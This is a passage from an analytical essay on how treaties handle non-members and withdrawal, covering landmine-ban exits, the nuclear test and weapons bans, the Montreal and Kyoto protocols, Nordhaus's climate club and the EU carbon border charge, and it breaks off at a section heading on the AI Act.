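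In 2024 the military commanders of Latvia and Estonia advised against leaving the landmine ban. In January Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that there were far more efficient modern weapons, that mines did little against armoured units, and that troops would have to watch the minefields day and night. In December his Estonian counterpart, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was no need to leave. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland nonetheless recommended leaving, to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice".

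In those three months, Trump had returned to office and European governments had become less sure that American forces would defend them, but mines had not become more effective. The governments' doubts may have made them want every weapon they could get, though the ministers spoke only of Russia and Belarus. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the ban campaign, suspects that the governments wanted to show voters they were doing something. She asks how mines could protect anyone from drones, The Insider reports.

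Gabelnick's doubts about the weapon may be right, but the governments' decision also depended on the risk of keeping the ban, which binds a member even if its enemy uses mines. That risk seems small when war with a country outside the treaty seems remote, as it did when the Baltic states joined in the 2000s. If war seems likely, the member has to plan to fight without a weapon that the other side has in large numbers.

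The exit clause made waiting risky. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state at war when the six months end must stay in until the war is over. Negotiators wanted to keep members from dropping the ban just when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave before it knows whether one will come. These five still had time to leave, unlike Ukraine, which was already at war.

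Countries that left the treaty now plan to produce mines. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The planned purchase is more than a quarter of the number of mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028.

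### Whether the ban held elsewhere

Norway, the only other NATO country that borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its border is short and in the far north, so it has less to fear from a land invasion, but its decision shows that bordering Russia did not make leaving inevitable. Finland had joined Norway and the other Nordic countries in reaffirming their commitment to the ban in October 2024, less than six months before it announced that it was preparing to leave.

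No country outside Russia's neighbourhood has followed the five in withdrawing. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new members since 2017, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. After these changes, the treaty had 162 members, and 35 states were outside it. Croatia finished clearing its mines in March 2026.

Members have also accused each other of breaking the ban. In July 2025, mines injured Thai soldiers on the border with Cambodia, and four days of fighting followed. Thailand said Cambodian troops had recently laid the mines, and it used the treaty's procedure to demand an explanation through the UN secretary-general. Cambodia denied the accusation and said the mines were old. A British mine expert told Reuters that mines shown in photographs had been in the ground for a few months at most. If he is right, the treaty did not stop Cambodian troops from laying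 mines, though their government still thought it necessary to deny it.

At least 22 other members expressed concern about the withdrawals, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the public reaction to these and other threats to the treaty "relatively muted". The treaty sets no penalty for leaving, and many of the remaining members depend on Poland, Finland and the Baltic states to defend NATO's eastern border.

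## Two nuclear treaties: one that waited for the major powers and one that did not

The negotiators of two nuclear treaties made opposite choices about who had to join before the treaty took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, so it has never entered into force. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which outlaws the weapons as well as testing, needed ratification by any 50 states. It entered into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members.

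### Forty-four named states

Members of the test-ban treaty promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Earlier treaties had banned tests in the atmosphere and limited the size of underground ones.

An annex to the treaty lists the 44 states. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that they were the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, with nuclear power stations or research reactors. The list included Peru and Bangladesh as well as every state that had a bomb or might soon build one. Britain, China and Russia wanted such a list because they did not want to stop testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. India objected to a clause that made its own ratification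 a condition for the treaty to take effect, and used the forum's consensus rule to block the treaty. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023 to "mirror" the American position, as the Arms Control Association puts it. Russia remains a signatory, so, like the United States and China, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose.

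Several holdouts have reasons to wait for each other. Around 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did. Egypt has linked its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is watching what India does. Even if all of these states ratified, North Korea alone could keep the treaty from entering into force.

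The states that have ratified hold regular conferences to urge the others to ratify, but they cannot shorten the list of 44 states whose ratification the treaty needs to take effect. They regretted in their 2025 conference declaration, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that no listed state had made progress for many years. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* shows that Tonga signed and ratified on 7 July 2026. This was the 179th ratification, but it did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the 44.

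### A working network for a treaty not in force

The signatories began building the treaty's institutions without waiting for ratification, setting up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna in November 1996. The commission is usually called the CTBTO, after the organisation it will become if the treaty takes effect. Its members include the United States, China and Russia.

The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations had passed certification.

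| Type of station | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves through the ground, mainly from underground explosions | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the sea | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Air-pressure waves too low for people to hear | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

Seismic stations are usually the first to detect an underground test. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the two produce different patterns of waves. Analysts locate the source by comparing when the waves arrive at several stations.

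Proof that an explosion was nuclear comes from radioactive traces, because a large enough chemical blast produces similar seismic waves. An underground nuclear explosion creates radioactive xenon, a gas that barely reacts with rock and can leak out through cracks weeks later. In 2013, 55 days after a North Korean test, a station in Japan detected xenon consistent with that explosion. Factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so analysts have to know the normal background level and use weather models to trace the gas to its likely source.

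The stations send their data to Vienna in near real time, and the CTBTO passes the raw data and its own analysis to the signatories. They judge for themselves whether anyone has carried out a nuclear test, which probably makes it easier for states that have not ratified the treaty to take part. In 2025 the CTBTO certified a new infrasound station in China and ran a course in Russia for the country's station operators, more than a year after Russia revoked its ratification. Twenty-two countries have also signed agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings.

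But the CTBTO is short of money. Much of its equipment is ageing, and it warns that running instruments beyond their useful life is "not viable". Even so, in late 2025 its members froze its budget for two years.

The larger gap is that the CTBTO cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. For now it can only rehearse them, and it planned a full-scale exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014. Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a test can request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and inspectors can go if 30 of the 51 states on the executive council agree.

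### Whether the treaty stopped the tests

Eight countries have carried out 2,055 nuclear tests since 1945, half of them American, according to *Good news* (Lendon, 2026). But since Pakistan's last test in May 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion, six times between 2006 and 2017. In January 2026 the world passed its previous record for the longest period without a test.

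The treaty cannot have caused all of this restraint. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992, before negotiations on the treaty had begun. An American moratorium became law the following month. India and Pakistan announced moratoria after their 1998 tests without signing the treaty.

The treaty better explains why France and China stopped testing. France began a final series of tests in the Pacific in 1995, despite protests around the world, and ended it in January 1996. China held its last test that July, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. Both had indicated that they would stop once the treaty was ready. China had carried out only 45 tests and probably had much to learn from more, so stopping was a real concession. However, China made this concession while negotiating and signing the treaty, which it has never ratified.

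Self-interest may also explain why the United States, at least, has not resumed full nuclear tests. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if it did, other countries would follow and gain a chance to catch up. American laboratories already have data from more than a thousand explosions. They also run "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, according to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*.

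But the American moratorium serves this interest only while other countries also refrain from testing. The treaty can help discourage them from testing by providing a common rule and a monitoring network that would expose a large violation. It has probably helped prolong moratoria that began without it, though they might have lasted anyway.

### American and Russian threats to resume testing

In October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It was therefore unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. A week later, Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to prepare for tests.

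In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said the United States would match the nuclear tests he alleged China and Russia were already conducting in secret (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). This ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere but suggested small ones underground, for which he gave no date.

Yeaw's main evidence was a tremor that instruments in Kazakhstan recorded on 22 June 2020. He said it was a Chinese nuclear test in a large underground cavity. Testing in a cavity, a technique known as decoupling, muffles the blast because the explosive is not packed tightly against rock. American officials put the explosion at about ten tonnes of TNT, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”*. China called the allegations "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International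 Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of a test in satellite images of China's test site.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said that the organisation had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that its network can detect only explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more. If the American estimate is right, the alleged test was fifty times too small to detect, so his statement is not evidence for or against the accusation.

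Yeaw argued that this makes the treaty "basically a fig leaf". He has a point about the sensors, but the treaty also provides for on-site inspections of doubtful events, which cannot begin while the United States and the other holdouts stay out. Even with inspections, inspectors might not get the votes they need to go, or might not find a small cavity in a remote part of Xinjiang. By October 2026, American scientists had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting muffled tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Yeaw also said that future arms talks might cover testing and ways to verify limits on it (Sputnik, 2026, *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions*).

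Russia denies testing in secret and says it will keep its moratorium as long as others do. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November 2026 that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026). Four days later, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration does not mention testing.

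### A ban that no nuclear power joined

The governments behind the 2017 treaty decided not to wait for the nuclear powers. All nine boycotted the negotiations, and 122 states adopted the text. In October 2020, when the treaty was close to the fifty ratifications it needed to enter into force, the Associated Press reported that the United States had sent letters urging states that had ratified it to withdraw. None did, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

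The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bars its members from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). Members also may not let another country station such weapons on their territory, and they must help people harmed by past use and testing. The treaty is in force, so its 75 members are now bound by a ban on nuclear tests, though none of them was likely to conduct one.

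By the end of November 2026, another 26 states had signed the ban without ratifying it (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026). The members include South Africa, Mexico, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and three EU countries (Austria, Ireland and Malta), but no NATO country. Nearly all had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons by joining the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban also forbids them to host the weapons or help anyone else with them, but few had any plans to do either.

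The treaty's supporters hope to stigmatize nuclear weapons, as campaigners did with landmines. They point first to decisions by banks and pension funds. In January 2018, six months after the UN conference adopted the treaty, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing social and international changes. The treaty may well have contributed, but Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded such companies more than a decade earlier. Losing some shareholders also does little harm to these companies, because their customers are governments that want the weapons.

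Supporters also say the treaty has changed how diplomats talk about nuclear weapons. At their first meeting, in June 2022, its members condemned all nuclear threats, and that November the leaders of the G20 group of large economies called such threats "inadmissible". Russia's threats over Ukraine gave the G20 a reason to say this even without the treaty. In March 2025 the treaty's members rejected nuclear deterrence itself, in a declaration written without the states that rely on deterrence. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) calls the declaration the strongest condemnation of deterrence by any multinational forum.

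No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the ban. In April 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades (RTTNews, *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns*, 2026). Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in February. Five years is a short time to judge a ban that aims to change attitudes, but so far governments with nuclear weapons have moved away from disarmament.

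The ban's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and 46 countries outside the treaty came as observers, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Members agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. They also urged nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early-warning systems.

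Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. The week before, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had just expanded its compensation law for test victims. Neither measure affects the nuclear weapons the two countries still have. The conference may have influenced the timing, but victims in both countries had campaigned for many years before the treaty existed.

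### What each entry rule cost

The test ban's named list gave each of the 44 states a veto and also made ratification a small commitment. When Russia ratified in 2000, the US Senate had already rejected the treaty, so Russia could take the diplomatic credit knowing that the full obligations were unlikely to start soon. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia later had only to pass a law to withdraw its ratification. A member of a treaty in force would have had to give six months' notice and explain what "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, under the withdrawal clause that Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) describes.

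If the test ban had required ratification by any 60 states, as the Rome Statute did, it could have taken effect in the early 2000s with Britain and France as members. Inspections would then have been possible in those two countries, but not in the United States or China. Russia probably would not have ratified on those terms, since it would have bound itself while its main rivals stayed out.

The weapons ban avoided the veto, but its low threshold let it take effect without any state that would have to disarm. The nuclear powers would have refused to join even if the threshold had been higher. The low threshold did, however, let states with no nuclear weapons write strict rules that required little of them. The landmine treaty also had a low threshold, but many of its members had mines, and they destroyed millions of them.

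The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by only three named states (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) and any 40 others. It entered into force in 1970, less than two years after opening for signature. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons by then, stayed out until 1992 but could not delay it. Negotiators can also choose a rule between this one and one that requires every major power to ratify. The ozone treaty's entry rule counted members' share of world consumption as well as their number, and an AI treaty could use a similar measure rather than give the United States and China a veto by name.

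## The ozone and climate treaties: what it costs to stay out

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, took effect with about thirty members and now includes every member of the United Nations. The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and Canada later withdrew. Under both treaties, governments were to pay for something that benefits every country, whether or not it pays, so each had a reason to free-ride, or leave the work to others. The Montreal Protocol made free-riding expensive by restricting trade with non-members, while Kyoto had no penalty for them.

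### Trade bans, money and a share of world consumption

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because the chemicals are stable and don't burn. Because they are so stable, they last long enough to reach the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In Montreal, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later to end it almost completely.

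*Article 4* of the ozone treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban trade in the main CFCs with non-members. The ban covered imports from 1990 and exports from 1993. The original 1987 version, also available from UNEP, required only developing-country members to stop exporting to non-members. Other members could keep exporting, but from 1993 those exports would count towards their own limits.

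Members also agreed to stop importing from non-members any goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible.

Under these rules, a country that stayed out would lose its CFC suppliers if it had no factories of its own, and most of its customers if it did. The rules also limited leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries outside an agreement. A company that moved its CFC production to a non-member could not sell the output back to members.

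Article 4 exempts an outsider if the members find that it is fully complying with the treaty's limits and has reported its data. This made the trade ban easier to defend against charges of protectionism. The article also treats a member as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, so a member that does not ratify a later amendment can lose trade too. The most recent amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Its trade ban starts in 2033.

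Poorer countries had done little to deplete the ozone layer and feared that refrigeration would become more expensive. The *1987 Montreal Protocol* gave developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to meet its limits. In 1990 members added a fund, now in Article 10, to pay the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Richer members finance the fund, which has approved more than $4 billion in grants.

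Article 16 required at least eleven ratifications for the treaty to take effect, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. No state had a formal veto, but the treaty could hardly have taken effect without the United States, which used more than a quarter of the world's CFCs.

### How the remaining countries joined

The Montreal Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, and its first members accounted for more than four-fifths of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. China and India were not among them. Both used few CFCs per person but expected to make many more refrigerators, and they wanted help with the cost of substitutes. In London in June 1990, richer members promised $160 million over three years and up to $80 million more if other large countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

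Trade seems to have mattered more to South Korea. It had been expanding its CFC production, but its companies exported cars, refrigerators and electronics to member states, and it joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the phase-out to protect its exports.

When Timor-Leste ratified the Montreal Protocol in September 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined. It is hard to tell how much the trade rules contributed to this and how much the fund to help developing countries comply did, because members agreed on the money only months after the first import bans began. Many small countries used hardly any CFCs and imported all of them, so they gave up little by joining and avoided losing their supply.

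*Montreal Protocol*, a Wikipedia article, cites projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. The protocol's members have still had to work on enforcement. *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, a chapter by the World Trade Organization's secretariat, describes the licences they require for trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. Members introduced the licences in 1997, after smugglers had built up a black market in CFCs. Scientists later found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen after 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had been a member for two decades. The emissions fell again after the findings became public.

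### Cheap substitutes and American support

Some economists give the trade ban much less credit. They argue that the treaty succeeded because compliance was cheap and the largest user of CFCs wanted it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. It estimated that the benefits would still be well over $1 trillion if no other country acted. The United States therefore had good reason to act alone, and it had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

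DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell substitutes, and a treaty would stop foreign rivals from undercutting them with cheaper CFCs. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s by more than the treaty required, which suggests that they were following their own interests.

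The low cost of compliance explains why rich countries agreed to the treaty better than it explains why everyone else did. South Korea and India could have let rich countries save the ozone layer while Korean and Indian companies sold cheap CFCs. Some substitutes were not ready in 1987, and companies invested in them partly because they expected the treaty to create a market. But the low cost still matters when comparing this treaty with others, because a modest penalty for staying out is enough to persuade countries to join only if joining is fairly cheap.

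### A game with ten states

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) summarises research by Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, on how a treaty can make joining worthwhile for states that care only about their own interests. Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found very few that got countries to contribute much more to a global public good than they would have anyway. Those few included penalties in other areas, such as trade restrictions.

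In an example with ten equal states, each can pay 4 to comply with a treaty, and each state's compliance gives 1 to every state, including itself. Complying therefore leaves a state 3 worse off, whatever the others do. If all ten comply, each receives 10 and pays 4, so each is 6 better off than if nobody complied. But if the other nine comply, a state does better still by dropping out, because it receives 9 and pays nothing, so no state complies when each decides alone.

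Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each member's ban costs an outsider 0.5. Joining still costs a state 3, but it avoids the bans. With six members, the bans cost an outsider 3, so it is indifferent between joining and staying out, but with seven they cost it 3.5, so it gains by joining.

| Other states inside | Joins | Stays out, no trade ban | Stays out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
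| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |

With the trade ban, two outcomes are stable. If nobody has joined, nobody wants to go first, because the first member would lose 3. If everybody has joined, nobody wants to leave, because a state that left would fall from 6 to 4.5. Anything in between tends towards one of these. A treaty with five members would lose them, because each would do better outside, while a treaty with eight would attract the other two.

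An entry threshold helps states get from the bad outcome to the good one. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until seven states have ratified it. A state can then ratify early without risk, because it has no obligations unless six others ratify too. When six have ratified, the seventh gets 3 by joining and 0 by refusing, since the treaty cannot take effect without a seventh state. Once the treaty is in force, the other three states also do better by joining.

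A threshold without a trade ban would achieve less. Seven states might still bring the treaty into force, but the three outsiders would get 7 each and the members only 3, so every state would try to be one of the three. If the threshold were ten, a single holdout could keep the treaty from taking effect, as has happened with the nuclear test ban.

The example assumes that the bans cost members nothing and that outsiders do not retaliate. If a ban hurt members badly, outsiders might doubt that members would enforce it. With CFCs, members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because it protected their companies from cheaper imports. Customs officers must also be able to recognise the banned goods, which is easier for a chemical or an advanced AI chip than for software.

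Trade bans do not always persuade a large country to join a treaty. The 1989 Basel Convention also forbids trade in hazardous waste with non-members, but it lets members make separate agreements with them. The United States has such agreements and has never ratified the convention. The brief *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* still recommends that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider banning all plastic imports from non-members.

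### Kyoto without a penalty

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for industrialised countries. The United States signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001.

Kyoto's rule for taking effect also used shares of emissions. At least 55 states had to ratify, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent, so once it refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had produced about 17 percent. In May 2004 the EU agreed to support Russia's bid to join the WTO, and Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. The treaty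 took effect in February 2005.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to bring its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave, saying that complying would cost about C$14 billion. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent. Canada avoided this because its withdrawal took effect two weeks before the first period ended. "There were no penalties for dropping out," Nordhaus said of Kyoto in a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014).

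### Emissions at home and in imports

A country can reduce its own emissions by closing a steel plant and importing the steel, but the foreign plant that replaces it may pollute just as much. A country's carbon footprint avoids this problem by counting the emissions from producing everything its residents consume and invest in, wherever it is made.

In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) used both measures to test Kyoto's effect. They had built a database of footprints for 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, described in *Carbon Footprints*. Their main difficulty was that countries with Kyoto limits might have been cutting emissions anyway.

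They dealt with this by using membership of the International Criminal Court. Countries that joined the court were also more likely to accept Kyoto limits, presumably because their governments favoured international agreements in general. But joining a criminal court should not itself affect emissions. They hoped to separate the treaty's effect from that of a government's interest in the climate by looking only at the part of Kyoto participation that court membership could predict.

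Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto limits reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce its carbon footprint. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on emissions worldwide.

That conclusion depends on court membership having no other connection with emissions, which is doubtful for EU countries. All or nearly all of them joined the court, and they also adopted a common climate policy during these years. Economic models usually predict much less leakage. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 such studies in 2014 and found that typically 5 to 25 percent of the emissions saved would reappear elsewhere. So Kyoto may have achieved more than Aichele and Felbermayr found, but it did nothing to discourage companies from moving production abroad. Felbermayr (2018)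 used the findings to argue for a border adjustment tax, a tax on imports based on the emissions from making them.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus studied what penalty would persuade countries to join a stronger climate agreement. Each country bears only a small part of the damage from its own emissions. If a country has 10 percent of the world economy and suffers 10 percent of the damage, it has reason to set a carbon price at only a tenth of the level that would be best for the world. In his simplest model, agreements without penalties hold together only if they have two or three members.

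Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members each set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. Members also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution making the goods caused. He tested this with a model of 15 countries and regions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. For each of the 44 combinations, he looked for a coalition that no group of countries would want to join or leave.

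| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins with a tariff of about 2 percent or more |
| $50 | A tariff of 5 percent or more achieves over 90 percent of the possible gains |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even with a 10 percent tariff |

In the model, no country joins the coalition at any carbon price if there is no tariff. When the model starts with Kyoto's original group of industrialised countries and no penalties, the coalition collapses every time.

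The results are worse at $100 because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive, while the tariff costs an outsider the same. At medium tariffs, a $100 target even produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target, because so many countries stay out. The tradeoff between depth and participation remains, and the tariff only changes the point at which it starts to matter.

Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join the other high-income countries in a club with a $25 carbon price. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if the club had a 4 percent tariff on outsiders. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain from tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and the rest from avoiding $15.6 billion in losses from other countries' tariffs.

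These gains arise because a large importer that imposes a small tariff can push down the prices foreign sellers charge. In this model, unlike the ten-state example, a country can profit from starting a club alone. The United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member of a club with a 2 percent tariff. That would make a coalition easier to start, but the gain depends on no other country retaliating.

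Nordhaus proposes amending international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. The WTO normally changes its rules by consensus, though, so the countries facing the tariffs would have to agree. He acknowledges the danger to the trading system and presents the club as an illustration rather than a specific proposal. He also leaves out payments between members, because disputes over how to divide them could break up the coalition. Judging by the ozone fund, payments can help if members agree on a narrow purpose for them.

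### The EU's border charge in its first year

No government has set up a club like Nordhaus's, but the EU now charges importers for the emissions from making certain foreign goods. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) took full effect on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates at a price linked to the EU's carbon market. ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026) puts that price at about €70 to €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Importers will hand in the first certificates in 2027.

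At those prices, an importer would owe about €150, before deductions, on each tonne of steel that caused two tonnes of emissions. The deductions are large at first because European factories still receive free emission allowances, which the EU plans to phase out by 2034.

Nordhaus considered charges on the carbon in imports but preferred a uniform tariff. He thought carbon charges would be complicated and do little to persuade other countries to act, because they cover only the carbon in traded goods. They would barely affect a country that burns coal mainly for its own electricity.

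The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is complex. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026) notes that the list of default emission values runs to more than 2,400 pages. The EU exempts importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes a year of the main covered goods, which should spare about 90 percent of importers while keeping 99 percent of emissions within the scheme. Iron and steel made up 98 percent of covered imports by weight in the first days of January, and Turkey, China and India were among the main sources, according to SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly* (2026).

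He may have been too pessimistic about the effect on other governments. The EU deducts any carbon price that a producer has paid abroad, so a foreign government can keep the money by charging for carbon itself. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that the recognised schemes include those of Turkey, China, India, South Korea and Britain. The European charge gave China a reason to extend its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, which it did in 2025. But China had started its market for power stations in 2021 and had long planned to add other industries.

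Norway and Iceland will apply the EU's carbon border charge at their own borders from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*. This is a small step for them because they already take part in the EU's carbon market.

Other countries are contesting the charge. On 25 September 2026 the WTO set up a panel to hear a complaint from Russia. *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) explains that the case also concerns the free allowances that the EU gives its own factories, which Russia calls an illegal export subsidy. Financial Express' *India joins Russia-EU CBAM dispute to protect exporers' interests* lists India and 17 other governments, including the United States and China, that reserved the right to take part. Even if the panel rules against the EU, an appeal could leave the case unresolved, because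 the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019.

The United States is also acting outside the WTO. In October its trade representative opened an investigation into the charge. The Indian Express' *US begins probe into EU’s carbon border tax* (2026) describes such an investigation as often the first step towards retaliation. The EU had already promised the United States more flexibility in a 2025 trade deal. A clause in India's own deal with the EU could entitle it to the same concessions, so concessions to one large outsider may spread to others. Before the UN climate summit in November, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) reported growing global opposition to the charge.

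On 1 December the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to expand the charge anyway, adding 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028. Without this change, a foreign company could avoid the charge by turning its steel into furniture before shipping it. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* says the value of covered imports will rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The deal also allows temporary exemptions if the charge causes severe harm within the EU, according to Shah and Meijer's *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026).

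The new rules also target "resource shuffling", in which a company with several plants sends its cleanest output to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere. Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes how the company can then pay less without cutting its total emissions. This was less of a problem for the ozone treaty because every country eventually joined, which left no buyers outside it.

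The charge is also still small for most of the countries it affects. ETV Bharat cites an estimate that India's exports to the EU that are exposed to the charge equal 0.2 percent of its economy. Iron and steel account for 90 percent of those exports, so Indian steelmakers have good reason to measure and reduce their emissions, but the government has much less reason to change its overall climate policy.

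## The global minimum tax and the EU AI Act: rules that reach foreign firms

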